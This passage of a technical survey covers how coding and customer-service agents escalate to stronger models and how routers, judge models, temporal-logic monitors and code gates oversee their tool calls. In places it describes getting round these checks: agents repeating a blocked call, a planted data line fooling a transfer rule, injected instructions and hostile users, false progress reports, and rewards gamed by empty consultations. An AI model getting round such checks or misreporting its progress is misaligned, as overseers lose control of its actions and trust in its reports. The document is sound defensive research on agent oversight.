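The study covers choices between two options, with known costs and a human to defer to. The human's decision counted as the correct answer, so help was always right. The percentages therefore can't predict how often a coding agent would consult a stronger model. But a coding agent also has to weigh its own chances of being right against the cost of help, and nothing suggests that it estimates those chances better when the helper is a model. So the recommendation to measure each executor's behaviour before deployment still applies, but the formula needs a correction for a helper that makes mistakes.

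### When the stronger model can also be wrong

*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) adds that correction. Suppose the stronger model is right 90% of the time. Escalating the refund fix then has an expected cost of $5 plus 10% of $20, or $7. An agent with a 70% chance of being right has an expected loss of $6 if it carries on, so it should no longer escalate. The threshold falls from 75% to 65%. In general, the threshold is q − c/L, where q is the chance that the stronger model is right.

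When errors are expensive, the price of help barely affects the threshold in this formula. If a wrong payment edit costs $500 and a consultation costs $0.25, about what the advisor added to the cost of Schmalbach's test run, the threshold is 89.95%. The decision then depends mainly on which of the two models is more likely to be right about this edit. The formula assumes that the executor hands the edit over, rather than asking for advice it could reject.

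Shaikh focuses mainly on when a model should hand over. A model can detect halfway through an answer that it is likely to fail, and handing over then saves the cost of finishing. This saving raises the threshold by the cost of the remaining work divided by L. With $2 of work left on the refund fix, the threshold would rise from 65% to 75%.

However, this calculation compares only two options, handing over now and finishing alone. The executor can also work a little longer and decide later, with more evidence. Mathematicians call this an optimal stopping problem and solve it backwards from the last step, where there is nothing more to learn and the simple threshold applies. One step earlier, the executor compares the expected loss from escalating now with the expected loss from working one more step and then making the best decision. Repeating this back to the start gives a threshold for every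 step.

Shaikh simulated answers of 40 steps from a model that succeeds 60% of the time. The simple rule started with a threshold of 82.8%, so it escalated 62% of the tasks at the first step, when it had almost no evidence. The optimal rule kept its threshold between 2% and 8% until the final step, when the threshold rose to 75%. It escalated 40% of tasks and got 96.0% right, while the simple rule escalated 68% and got 93.4% right at a higher cost. The simulation follows the theory's assumptions, so it checks the mathematics but doesn't show how real models behave.

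The only downside of waiting in this simulation was a little extra computing for each step. The same is true when a model is writing an answer, but an agent acts as it goes. If one of its steps releases a payment change, the damage happens before the final answer, and the formula doesn't account for that damage.

The paper's central claim is that calibration matters more than the decision rule. An estimate is well calibrated if, for example, tasks given an 80% chance of success succeed 80% of the time. Shaikh proves that when the executor uses the simple threshold, the average extra cost of a bad estimate is at most L, the cost of a wrong fix, times the average error in the estimate. If a wrong fix costs $20 and the estimate is off by ten percentage points on average, bad estimates add at most $2 per decision.

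This limit doesn't prove that calibration always matters more. In the simulation, the optimal rule beat the simple one by 2.6 points, although both used the same estimates. The better argument is that no threshold can separate tasks on which the model is confidently wrong from tasks it will solve, because they look exactly alike. When Shaikh gave 30% of the failing tasks the confidence signals of successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The escalation rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, when it should have risen.

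Good calibration is not enough either. A model that solves 62% of its tasks and gives every task a 62% chance of success is perfectly calibrated, but a developer can't use those estimates to choose which tasks to escalate. Shaikh therefore recommends the Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimate and the outcome, which also penalises estimates that don't separate likely successes from likely failures.

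The paper tests a simpler version on two real models, the 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder. On 257 short Python tasks, the small model solved 62.3% and the large one 80.9%. The large model solved 54 of the 97 tasks that the small one failed, so even perfect escalation could reach only 83.3%. While the small model wrote, a program estimated its chance of success from the model's next-token probabilities. If the estimate fell below 50%, the program stopped the small model and gave the task to the large one.

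The program handed over 37% of the tasks, on average 29% of the way through, and the pair solved 74.7%. A common alternative is to let the small model finish and then escalate its least confident answers. This alternative needed 21,273 tokens to reach 75%, while early handover needed 14,841. The pair generated slightly fewer tokens than the small model did alone, but this count weights both models' tokens equally, so the real cost was higher.

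The estimate was mediocre. Given a task the small model would solve and one it would fail, the estimate ranked them correctly about 76% of the time at the end of the answer and hardly better than chance at the start. The test also covered only one pair of small, older models on one benchmark and used a constant threshold, so it doesn't show whether optimal stopping helps in practice.

In the method Shaikh calls self-escalation, a separate program, not the small model, decides when to switch to the stronger model by reading the small model's token probabilities. This works only if the developer can see those probabilities while the small model is writing. Many commercial services provide them afterwards or not at all, so developers who run the small model through such a service need another signal.

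### A controller that acts on the model's progress report

A router chooses which model handles the next request, so switching to the stronger model doesn't depend on a tool call that the executor might fail to make. If the request reaches the chosen model, that model receives the conversation and writes the next step itself, so the executor doesn't have to pass on the material or follow advice. The main uncertainty is whether the router switches at the right moment.

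In *AgentCollab* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the small model's assessment of its own progress still determines when the large model takes over. The large model plans the task and then gives control to the small one. After each step, the small model writes a short summary of what has changed, followed by TRUE if it has made significant progress and FALSE if it hasn't. On FALSE, ordinary code gives control to the large model for a limited number of steps. The limit starts at two and grows by two for each consecutive report of no progress, up to a maximum. The small model resumes when the large one reports progress or reaches the limit.

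On 289 questions that require searching the Chinese web, a small model in one agent system got 18.3% right and a large one got 34.6%. Together they got 33.9% and took about three quarters as long as the large model alone. Switching between them at random got 22.3%, so the progress reports helped in deciding when to switch. In another system, WebSailor, the small model got 14.2%, the large one 25.5%, and the pair 22.5%.

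An executor that wrongly reports progress doesn't get help. Gao and colleagues found that the rate of such false reports was about 3% in the first system and 7% in WebSailor. They link WebSailor's higher rate to weaker instruction-following. By their manual count, the models corrected more than 95% of the false reports within one step. That is good enough for web research, where a wasted search does little harm, but an executor can change the payment code in a single step. When the models reported only every fifth step, accuracy fell to 31.8% in the first system and 19.4% in WebSailor.

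The quality of the small model also seems to matter. In WebSailor, a 7-billion-parameter model paired with a 32-billion one got 22.5%, but a 3-billion model with the same partner got only 12.8%. The pair with the largest gap between its models did badly, which doesn't fit Gao and colleagues' claim that collaboration works better when the gap is larger. The 3-billion model may have failed to notice that it was stuck, or it may have wasted the large model's work after taking over again, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

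Failed attempts took more steps and relied more on the large model than successful ones did. Hard tasks probably explain much of this, but some of the money spent on escalation still goes to tasks that neither model solves.

### A second model as judge

In NVIDIA's open-source router Switchyard, a separate judge model decides whether the executor needs help. As NVIDIA's *Escalation-Router Routing* described it on 3 August 2026, every conversation starts on a cheap model. From the third turn on, the judge reads a summary of recent events and looks for lasting trouble, such as repeated errors, loops, drifting off the task or claiming to be finished too early. If it finds any, Switchyard moves the conversation to the stronger model for the rest of the task. This keeps the cheap model from spoiling later steps, but the developer pays the higher price even for the easy ones.

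The judge can miss trouble because it works from a short summary. By default, the summary contains at most 14 recent messages, each cut to 300 characters, so the judge may miss a loop longer than that. Only a few lines of an edited function fit in 300 characters, which makes it hard for the judge to tell whether the edit is correct. If an agent opens the refund function in its first turn and changes it in its second, the edit is finished before the judge first runs. The judge checks for signs of struggle, so a wrong fix made smoothly and confidently may never trigger an escalation.

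Switchyard also keeps the task on the cheap model if the judge takes longer than five seconds, returns an error or gives an invalid answer. NVIDIA warns that a judge whose output limit is too small can fail this way on every turn without any visible error in the conversation. The router's statistics record judge errors, so a developer can set an alarm on them.

Even a successful escalation can be lost, because Switchyard normally stores its decision in the memory of one server process. If another process takes over, the conversation silently restarts on the cheap model. A shared database prevents this, though its entries expire after an hour by default. Switchyard can also carry an escalation over to the wrong conversation, because it identifies a conversation by its system prompt and first user message. If the web shop starts a maintenance task every hour with the same words, one difficult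 run could send later runs straight to the expensive model.

Tangedipalli and Singh (2026), in *How many of your agent's calls actually need a frontier model?*, tested this mode for LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents and works with NVIDIA. They ran 145 tasks, including customer support and incident investigation, and required two consecutive negative verdicts before a switch:

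| Set-up | Tasks solved | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 86.0% | $11.45 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, escalating to Opus 4.8 | 80.0% | $3.00 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning alone | 77.7% | $0.72 |

Routing was 74% cheaper than using Opus for everything. But it cost more than four times as much as the cheap model alone and scored only 2.3 points higher, less than the roughly 2.7-point variation between runs. Tangedipalli and Singh conclude that they can't say routing beat the cheap model. In its announcement of Switchyard, NVIDIA cites the 74% saving and the loss of about six points against Opus, but leaves out the cheap model's score.

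The tasks were easy for both models, so a harder set might show a larger benefit. Still, AgentCollab closed almost the whole gap between its two models on the Chinese web questions but saved only about a quarter of the time. In the Switchyard test, the router closed just over a quarter of the gap but saved most of the money. The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but a router that rarely calls the stronger model should not be expected to match it.

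The judge accounted for 21% of the routed spending because it ran on every turn until a task escalated. Tangedipalli and Singh divide the judge's cost by the price difference between the two models to find the minimum share of turns the cheap model must handle for routing to save money. Here that was $0.64 divided by $10.73, so routing would save money against Opus if the cheap model handled at least 6% of the turns, and it handled 93%. If the two models are similar in price, the required share can exceed 100%, in which case routing can't save money. The formula covers only cost, not whether the judge picks the right tasks.

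A poor judge can also escalate almost everything. Classmethod's *Automatically routing Slack agent requests with NeMo Switchyard* describes a set-up from August 2026 in which a developer also used the cheap model as the judge. The set-up used Switchyard's classifier, which rates how demanding a request is, rather than its escalation router. The judge passed a test during installation, but after a few days of use it had sent 279 of 302 calls (92.4%) to the strong model. Counting the calls to each model would reveal this mistake quickly. A judge that escalates too little is harder to notice because the lower bill looks like success.

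### A fixed rule for stuck tasks

LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards requests to models from many providers, can detect trouble without a judge. Its router normally sorts requests into tiers by apparent difficulty, and each tier has its own model. This classification ignores the assistant's messages by default, according to LiteLLM's *[Beta] Auto Routing* as of 23 November 2026. If an agent proposes a complicated plan and the user answers "yes", the router may rate the word "yes" and choose the cheapest model.

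The same problem arises when a cheap model is stuck and the user asks it to try something else. The message sounds simple, so the router sends it back to the model that was failing. As of 5 September 2026, Khalil's *Auto-Router* describes an optional remedy. The router checks the executor's last six tool calls, and if the newest one has occurred three times with the same arguments, or has failed three times, it sends the request to a model one tier higher.

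The rule checks the calls afresh for each request, regardless of its earlier decisions. If the stronger model tries something new, the newest call no longer matches the pattern and the cheap model gets the next request. If the cheap model then repeats the failed call, its earlier attempts are probably still among the last six calls, so the router immediately escalates again. Switching back and forth also costs more, because a provider can often reuse its stored processing of a conversation only while the same model continues it.

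A developer can predict exactly when this rule will fire, which isn't possible with a judge model, and can easily see what it will miss. For example, if an agent makes a slightly different wrong edit each time, it never repeats a call, so the rule won't fire as long as the edits run without errors, however far the agent is from a solution. In one widely used message format, tool results carry no error flag, so the router can detect only repetition.

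The rule can also fire when nothing is wrong. Suppose the web shop's agent runs a test command, makes an edit, runs the same command again, makes another edit and runs it a third time. That is a sensible way to fix a bug, but it contains three identical calls. The router would escalate even if each edit had brought the agent closer to a fix. A higher repeat threshold reduces these false alarms but delays help for agents that are stuck.

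The feature is off by default, and it can't be combined with the setting that keeps a whole session on one model. With that setting, the router repeats its earlier choice on most turns and never examines the tool calls.

LiteLLM has since added routers that estimate the chance of success directly. According to LiteLLM's *Auto Router Feature History* on 22 November 2026, version 1.103.0 introduced one that estimates the chance that the cheaper model can finish the whole task, and chooses the more capable model if that chance is below a threshold. An experimental version estimates the chance of success for both models, as Shaikh's formula requires. If its estimate is invalid, it falls back to the more capable model, whereas Switchyard stays with the cheaper one.

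Version 1.104.0 added these forecasts to the request logs, so a developer can now check their accuracy, for example by seeing whether the cheap model finishes about 80% of the tasks to which the router gave an 80% chance. This check requires running the cheap model on some tasks with low forecasts, because otherwise nobody learns how often it would have succeeded on them.

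## AgentLTL and Agent-C: rules checked against the record of tool calls

If the web shop's rule about payment changes is written precisely enough, a program can decide whether a run followed it, because the trace records both the consultation and the change. The program doesn't have to estimate whether a task is too hard for the cheap model, as a router does.

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) and *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) express such rules in temporal logic, a notation for which events must happen and in what order. The systems they describe, AgentLTL and Agent-C, can check each tool call against the rules before the harness runs it.

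### Writing "consult first" as a formula

Temporal logic adds a few operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". Three of them are enough to start with:

- F p ("finally") means that p happens now or at some later point.
- G p ("globally") means that p holds now and at every later point.
- p W q ("weak until") means that p holds until q happens, or to the end if q never happens.

Let `consult` stand for a call to the stronger model and `write` for an edit to a payment file. A developer who wants the executor to consult could write either of these rules:

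- F consult: a consultation eventually happens.
- (not write) W consult: no write happens before a consultation.

In the following run, the agent edits the refund function too early and consults afterwards:

| Step | Call | F consult | (not write) W consult |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the refund function | Undecided | Holds so far |
| 2 | Run the tests | Undecided | Holds so far |
| 3 | Edit the refund function | Undecided | Broken for good |
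| 4 | Run the tests | Undecided | Broken for good |
| 5 | Consult the stronger model | Satisfied | Broken for good |

After step 4, the trace still contains no consultation, but a program can't conclude that the agent has broken F consult, because the next call might be the consultation. It could conclude this only if the run ended there, and by then the edit would already be in the file. The order rule, (not write) W consult, fails at step 3, and no later call can repair it. A gate that checks this rule before each call can therefore refuse the edit.

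The order rule is also closer to what the shop wants. The run in the table satisfies F consult, even though the advice came too late to affect the edit. An agent that only reads files and answers a question breaks F consult but not the order rule.

However, the order rule allows any number of writes after a single consultation, the same gap as in Anthropic's "Hard rule". To close it, the developer can use G and an operator for the past, ◆ ("once"), which means that something has happened at an earlier point:

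For every file f: G (write(f) → ◆ advice(f))

Whenever the agent writes to a file f, it must already have received advice about f. A program can check this only if the trace connects each answer to a file. The shop's own tool, `ask_stronger_model`, could take the file path as an argument. Anthropic's advisor tool has an empty input, so a rule for it would need some other link, such as a new consultation since the last payment edit.

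### Which rules a gate can enforce

The order rule is what computer scientists call a safety property, which states that something bad never happens. F consult is a liveness property, which states that something good eventually does. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) builds on work on these properties by Lamport in the 1970s and by Alpern and Schneider in the 1980s. It determines which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program step by step and stopping it before a violation.

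Such a monitor can use only the steps so far. It can't allow a violation that a later step might repair, because the program might stop before that step. It also has to reject a forbidden run after a finite number of steps. Every forbidden run must therefore begin with a bad prefix, a finite series of steps that no continuation can make acceptable. The first three calls in the table are a bad prefix for the order rule. F consult has no bad prefix, because a consultation can always follow. Schneider concludes that such monitors can enforce only safety properties.

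His example is a rule that a program may not send messages after reading a file. The monitor for this rule has two states, "no file read" and "file read". Reading a file moves it to "file read", where it rejects any attempt to send. The payment gate would start in the state "no advice", where it rejects writes, and a successful answer would move it to "advice received", where it allows them. The gate wouldn't have to interpret the content of the edit or the advice.

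Adding a deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. A monitor can't enforce a rule that nobody waits forever for a shared resource, but it can enforce a maximum waiting time. Similarly, ten calls without a consultation are a bad prefix for the rule "consult within the first ten calls". But the monitor enforces this deadline by stopping the agent, which leaves the developer with an unfinished task and no advice.

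### Turning an obligation into a prohibition

Suppose the shop wants every task to include a consultation, even if the agent changes no payment files. The gate can't enforce this obligation directly, but it can treat finishing the task as an action and forbid it:

(not write and not finish) W advice

Here, `advice` means that the stronger model answered successfully, not just that the agent called it. The obligation to get advice becomes a prohibition on finishing without it, which the gate can check at each step.

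A stricter rule also excludes some acceptable runs. Schneider points out that a monitor that enforces a stricter policy also enforces any weaker policy that follows from it. Even a monitor that forbids every run prevents every violation. In the web shop, an agent that only has to explain a refund error message would now need advice before it could finish. The developer can avoid some of these unneeded requests by requiring advice before finishing only if the agent has opened a payment file.

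The prohibition cannot make the call succeed. If the stronger model's provider is down, the agent can neither write nor finish, and it may keep trying until it exhausts its budget. It then follows the rule without completing the task. The harness also has to record a run that hits a spending limit as failed, because otherwise a run could count as finished without the required call.

*More Enforceable Security Policies* describes monitors called edit automata, which can insert actions into a program's run and suppress others without stopping the program. In the web shop, such a monitor could hold back the payment edit and call the stronger model itself. The request would then go out even if the executor never decided to consult, although the provider might still fail to answer.

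When the advice arrives, the monitor should discard the edit it was holding, because the executor wrote that edit without the advice. The monitor should then pass the advice to the executor and let it write a new edit. The executor may still write the same edit as before.

### What blocking did to seven models

AgentLTL, published in July 2026, represents each tool call by its name, arguments, result and position in the trace. It offers ready-made tests such as Called and Before, which developers can combine with temporal operators. Before(consult, write) compares the first call to each tool and is false if either call is missing, so an agent that never writes would fail it. The payment rule must therefore be "no write, or Before(consult, write)".

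The textbook formula with `W` can also go wrong in AgentLTL. According to the paper's appendix, `Called` checks the whole trace, not just the current point. In a finished trace, a consultation at step 5 already counts at step 1, so the formula accepts the run in which the agent consulted too late. `Before` has a different weakness, because it counts a consultation that returned an error. Developers should test their rules on a few handwritten traces, including one with a late consultation and one with a failed consultation.

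AgentLTL gives each rule a weight and calculates a compliance score for the run:

C = 1 − (total weight of the broken rules) / (total weight of all rules)

Suppose the web shop gives a weight of 3 to consulting at all, 4 to consulting before the edit, and 3 to running the tests. The run in the table breaks only the order rule, so it scores 1 − 4/10, or 0.6, even though the agent did what the shop wanted to prevent. Because runs can earn partial credit, an average score of 0.9 doesn't mean that agents followed the whole procedure in 90% of runs.

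Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on twelve templates for procedures, such as repeating a step until a total is reached or treating even and odd numbers differently. Each template had five levels of difficulty, and the tasks required between 2 and 50 tool calls. The tools did simple arithmetic under names like `tool_a`, so a model couldn't guess the procedure from the names. For each task, a program worked out a correct trace and derived the rules from it. Each model completed 360 runs in each of three settings:

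- In the baseline setting, the agent ran freely and a program scored the trace afterwards.
- With block-and-warn, the harness refused any call that broke an enforceable rule and returned a warning. If the agent's next call was exactly the same, the harness let it through.
- With soft-block, the harness also refused such calls, but it ended the run after three violations of the same rule.

The table shows the average compliance score, with the share of correct final answers in brackets:

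| Model | Baseline | Block-and-warn | Soft-block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.617 (32.5%) | 0.717 (30.0%) | 0.623 (27.5%) |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.789 (50.8%) | 0.961 (91.1%) | 0.877 (50.0%) |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 0.874 (43.3%) | 0.829 (40.3%) | 0.799 (41.9%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.596 (55.6%) | 0.867 (78.6%) | 0.530 (32.5%) |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.909 (98.9%) | 0.896 (84.2%) | 0.937 (91.1%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.735 (94.4%) | 0.823 (71.1%) | 0.739 (64.4%) |
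| Kimi-K2.6 | 0.831 (82.8%) | 0.891 (76.7%) | 0.724 (59.7%) |

Block-and-warn improved compliance for five of the seven models. The two exceptions, Qwen3-Next-80B and Qwen3.5-397B, had the highest baseline scores. According to the paper's text, soft-block was the worst setting for four models, but its figures show this for only three: Qwen3-Next-80B, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6. For Qwen3.5-397B, soft-block was the best setting.

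The effect on accuracy was less encouraging. Block-and-warn raised average accuracy by about two percentage points, but only because Gemma-4-31B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved so much. The other five models were less accurate than at baseline, and soft-block reduced accuracy for all seven.

One likely reason is that the rules came from a single correct trace, so a harmless change in the order of calls also counted as a violation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 94.4% of its answers right at baseline with a compliance score of only 0.735, so many of its departures from the prescribed order evidently did no harm. When the harness blocked them, the model's accuracy fell to 71.1%. Schneider described this problem with overly strict rules. The web shop should therefore require only that the agent get advice before a payment edit.

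Soft-block stopped every call that broke an enforceable rule, but compliance still stayed well below 1 for most models. Blocking wrong calls doesn't make an agent issue the required ones, and stopping a run early leaves the remaining required calls undone. Elkoussy and Perez also warn that stopping mid-transaction can cause harm. For example, an agent might have marked a refund as paid but not yet sent the money.

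An agent can get past block-and-warn by repeating the call. In the experiments, agents did this after only about 1% of the blocks for breaking the overall sequence and about 4% of the blocks for wrong arguments. For payment code, even 1% is too much if the agent can avoid the block by removing the exception. AgentLTL has a stricter level that ends the run at the first violation, but the experiments didn't use it.

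Models most often broke rules about the overall sequence of calls. At baseline, they passed 11% to 69% of these checks, compared with 86% to 98% of the checks on the number of calls. AgentLTL's sequence rule requires every expected call to appear in order, so a single missing call also breaks it. The results may therefore be consistent with those of Anand and colleagues, who found that missing calls caused most failures and wrong order caused very few. Models also broke ordering rules by sending calls together when they should have made them one after another. An executor that requests advice and edits the refund function in the same reply makes the same mistake.

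### Training a model to follow the procedure

The compliance score can also serve as a reward in training. Training can reward F consult, the rule that a consultation happens at some point in the run, because the score can be computed after the run ends. A gate can't enforce this rule because it acts while the run is still unfinished.

Elkoussy and Perez trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small four-billion-parameter model, on 300 short tasks built from 15 simplified templates. The model attempted each task 16 times, and training made the behaviour from higher-reward attempts more likely. Half of the reward came from the compliance score, a quarter from the correctness of the answer, and a quarter from how closely the calls matched the correct trace.

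| Test tasks | Compliance before | Compliance after | Correct answers before | Correct answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full benchmark (360) | 0.562 | 0.775 | 13.4% | 57.2% |
| Patterns left out of training (39) | 0.628 | 0.803 | 7.7% | 46.2% |
| Known patterns, new tool names (39) | 0.647 | 0.772 | 23.1% | 61.5% |

The gains on new patterns and new tool names suggest that the model learned more than a fixed list of calls. Unlike most of the models under block-and-warn, it also became much more accurate. This is a good reason to train a model when following the procedure is the way to reach the right answer. A trained model also needs no extra check during each run.

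The cause of the improvement is less clear. On the full benchmark, the average number of calls fell from 50.5 to 9.1, because the untrained model often cycled through the tools without making progress. Some of the gain may come from ending these loops rather than from learning to make required calls. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the compliance score from those of the other two rewards.

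The trained model still solved none of the benchmark tasks that combined nested loops with branching. On a simpler nested-loop pattern, its accuracy fell from 85.7% to 14.3%, although that comparison covers only seven tasks. The experiment used one small model and artificial arithmetic tools, so it doesn't show whether the same training would teach a coding agent to consult a stronger model.

Even if it did, a developer would have to choose the reward carefully. A reward for calling the stronger model could teach the executor to send an empty question and ignore the answer. Also rewarding correct final results would discourage this. A compliance score of 0.775 still leaves many broken rules. For payment edits, training could therefore reduce how often the gate has to intervene, but it couldn't replace the gate.

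### Agent-C: checking that a compliant continuation exists

Agent-C lets developers write rules that combine the order of calls with conditions on their arguments and results. In its notation, the web shop's rule would look roughly like this:

```
before(
  edit_file(path = p), contains(p, "payments/"),
  a: ask_stronger_model(path = q),
  q == p && output(a) != "Error: no answer"
)
```

An Agent-C rule can require that before the agent edits a file in the payment folder, it has asked the stronger model about the same file and received something other than the error message for a failed consultation. AgentLTL's simple Before test accepts failed consultations and lets one consultation cover every later edit, and this rule prevents both. Agent-C's rules can also refer to the application's own data, such as who owns an order.

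Agent-C checks each call as follows:

1. The model proposes a tool call.
2. Agent-C adds the call to a copy of the trace and translates the trace and the rules into a logical formula.
3. Z3, a program that determines whether such formulas can be true, checks whether any continuation of this trace could still satisfy the rules.
4. If one could, the harness runs the call. Otherwise Agent-C discards the call and has the model generate another.

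With open-weight models, whose internal probabilities the developer can read, Agent-C can go back to an earlier point in the call and continue from there, but with commercial models it has to send a new request. If the model fails too many times, Agent-C adds an error message to the model's context and the agent tries again.

Kamath and colleagues prove that if the trace complied with the rules before a call, it still complies after any call that Agent-C allows. A trace complies if some continuation could satisfy the rules, even if the agent hasn't yet done everything they require. Suppose a rule requires the agent to consult after an edit. Agent-C allows the edit because a consultation could still follow. If the agent then tries to finish without one, Agent-C ends the run in an error state. It doesn't make the missing call, so the developer gets a clear warning but the edit remains unreviewed.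 The proof that a completed run satisfies every rule covers only runs that end without this error.

The experiments used τ-bench, in which an agent helps simulated customers with shop orders and flight bookings under a written policy. The policy includes rules such as identifying a customer before looking up an order. "Tasks completed" in the table counts only tasks that the agent solved without breaking a rule:

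| Model and tasks | Rules followed, alone | Rules followed, with Agent-C | Tasks completed, alone | Tasks completed, with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, retail | 37.7% | 100% | 25.5% | 53.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retail | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |
| GPT-5, retail | 91.9% | 100% | 71.0% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5, airline | 71.3% | 100% | 38.0% | 42.8% |

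The 100% follows from the design, because Agent-C enforced the same rules that the experimenters used to judge the runs. The completion rates are more informative, because they show that the checks didn't stop agents from doing their work and that the weaker model gained most. However, some of the improvement may come from counting a task as failed when an unrestricted agent solved it by breaking a rule.

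According to the paper's abstract, Claude Sonnet 4.5 alone followed the rules in 77.4% of cases. That figure matches an average over the ordinary tasks and 34 others in which a simulated user tried to make the agent break the policy. On the retail tasks with such a user, the model followed the rules only 23.5% of the time and did the harm the user intended in 29.4% of runs. With Agent-C, it did that harm in none of the runs. A user or a document could likewise tell the executor to skip consultations.

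Agent-C's checks lengthened an ordinary task with Qwen3-32B by 44%, from an average of 333 seconds to 480. Qwen3-8B completed fewer retail tasks when Agent-C had to send new requests (36.5%) than when it could go back within a call (42.1%).

Writing the rules may take less work than the notation suggests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 translated the retail policy into Agent-C rules, and Qwen3-8B scored the same with them as with human-written rules. But the gate would also enforce any translation mistake, so someone still has to review the translated rules.

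A formally correct gate can rest on a weak record. Some τ-bench rules require the customer's approval, which the benchmark's tool calls don't record. For the experiment, Kamath and colleagues gave the agent a tool named `action_confirmed`, which only adds the approval to the trace. The rule can therefore confirm only that the agent recorded an approval, not that the customer gave one. A tool named `advice_received` would have the same problem in the web shop, so the harness should create that entry itself when the stronger model's answer arrives.

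### When the trace lacks what the rule needs

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, a paper by Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues for a November 2026 workshop, examines how often existing records contain enough information for such rules. The researchers replayed recorded runs through MonPoly, an established program for checking temporal rules. The records came from three collections for security research: AgentDojo, in which attackers plant instructions in data the agent reads; STAC, in which individually harmless calls lead to a harmful one; and R-Judge, which contains records labelled safe or unsafe.

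The five tested rules all required approval before a risky kind of action, such as deleting data or transferring money. They have the same form as "advice before a payment edit". The rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks in the AgentDojo runs of GPT-4o, but also 29.3% of the runs without an attack.

The rules couldn't distinguish approved actions from unapproved ones because the records contained almost no approvals. Kekatos and colleagues found approvals in none of 6,899 AgentDojo runs, 6 of 483 STAC chains and 2 of 571 R-Judge records. Without approvals, the rule "no transfer without an earlier approval" flags every transfer. On AgentDojo, searching tool names for risky words would have produced the same results.

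Adding a field for approvals wouldn't have fixed this, because each AgentDojo run has only one user message, at the start, so the user can't approve anything the agent proposes later. In τ-bench, where users and agents talk back and forth, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contained an explicit approval before the agent changed any data. The web shop likewise has to give the agent a chance to consult the stronger model before the edit and a place to record the answer.

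Rules worked better when the trace held more relevant information. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, a rule that flagged every unapproved transfer caught 79.2% of successful attacks but also flagged 44.0% of harmless runs. A rule that flagged only transfers to recipients who hadn't appeared in earlier account data caught 70.0% of successful attacks and flagged 24.0% of harmless runs. There were only 25 harmless banking runs, but a comparison across many models confirmed the reduction in false alarms.

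This more precise rule was easy to fool. Kekatos and colleagues added a line to the recorded data that made the attacker look like a known recipient. The rule then accepted the transfer in 94% of the runs it had previously flagged. They fixed this by making the rule accept a recipient only from the result of a lookup that the agent had requested. The planted line then fooled the rule in none of the runs. On the original data, the weak and repaired rules had the same detection and false-alarm rates, so a developer would notice the difference only by testing an attack on the rule. The repair doesn't help if an attacker controls the lookup tool.

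A payment gate needs the same protection. If it searches the executor's context for text that looks like advice, a comment in a source file could satisfy the gate. The gate should accept only a result whose identifier matches a call to the stronger model.

Kekatos and colleagues propose recording twelve fields for each event, including the time, the object of the action, an approval identifier, and the state before and after. None of the three collections recorded the time of each event, which a rule would need to reject an approval that is too old. Advice can also go out of date if another developer changes the refund function after the stronger model has read it. The web shop could catch this by recording a fingerprint of the file with each answer and having the gate compare it with the file just before the edit. The shop would also have to add a field for the model that answered, because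 the proposed fields don't include a dedicated one.

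## Gates in code: an airline-booking experiment and Claude Code's hooks

A gate only controls whether a single call may run. If it blocks the call, the agent has to find another way to finish the task. In Elkoussy and Perez's experiments, most models became less accurate when the harness blocked their calls. Those gates enforced one exact sequence of calls, even where a different order did no harm. Gates did better in an experiment with airline bookings, where they were meant to block only changes that break the airline's policy.

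### Blocking forbidden bookings

In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) used the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a newer version of the customer-service benchmark on which Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C. Some of the booking tools check little more than whether a request is well formed. If the airline's policy forbids a cancellation, for instance because the customer has already flown part of the trip, the tool still cancels the booking and returns no error, so the agent can report success. With GPT-4o mini, an old and cheap model, 78% of failures were silent in this way.

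Likewise, the web shop's editing tool writes to a payment file whether or not the agent has consulted the stronger model.

A gate in this experiment is a small function that takes the tool's name, its arguments and the current state of the database, and returns either "allow" or "reject". It calls no language model and changes nothing. If it rejects a call, the harness doesn't run the tool and gives the agent the reason instead. The experiment used four gates:

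- The cancellation gate blocks cancellations that the rules on fare, timing, insurance and flown segments forbid.
- The baggage gate blocks updates that charge wrongly for bags or remove them against the policy.
- The passenger gate blocks any change to the number of passengers.
- The read-first gate blocks changes to a record that the agent hasn't read in the current session.

The agents attempted each of 50 tasks several times, with and without the gates:

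| Agent | Attempts per set-up | Success without gates | Success with gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 250 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o mini, repeated with new random seeds | 750 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 250 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The GPT-4o mini result is fairly solid, since the repeat run found almost the same gain. The result for GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, is less certain. Reddy and colleagues didn't repeat it, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. But the gates blocked calls in 43 of GPT-5.2's 250 attempts, so using a better model hadn't made them unnecessary.

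Most of GPT-4o mini's gain came from the 26 tasks on which a gate blocked something. Success on those tasks rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 it rose from 46.7% to 51.7%, which could be due to chance. The agent also became more consistent, as the share of tasks it solved on all five attempts rose from 8% without gates to 26% with them.

On one task, the customer gives false information to obtain a forbidden cancellation. Agents with gates solved it in all 16 attempts, while each set-up without gates solved it at most once in 16. The cancellation gate reads the booking itself, so the customer's story doesn't affect it.

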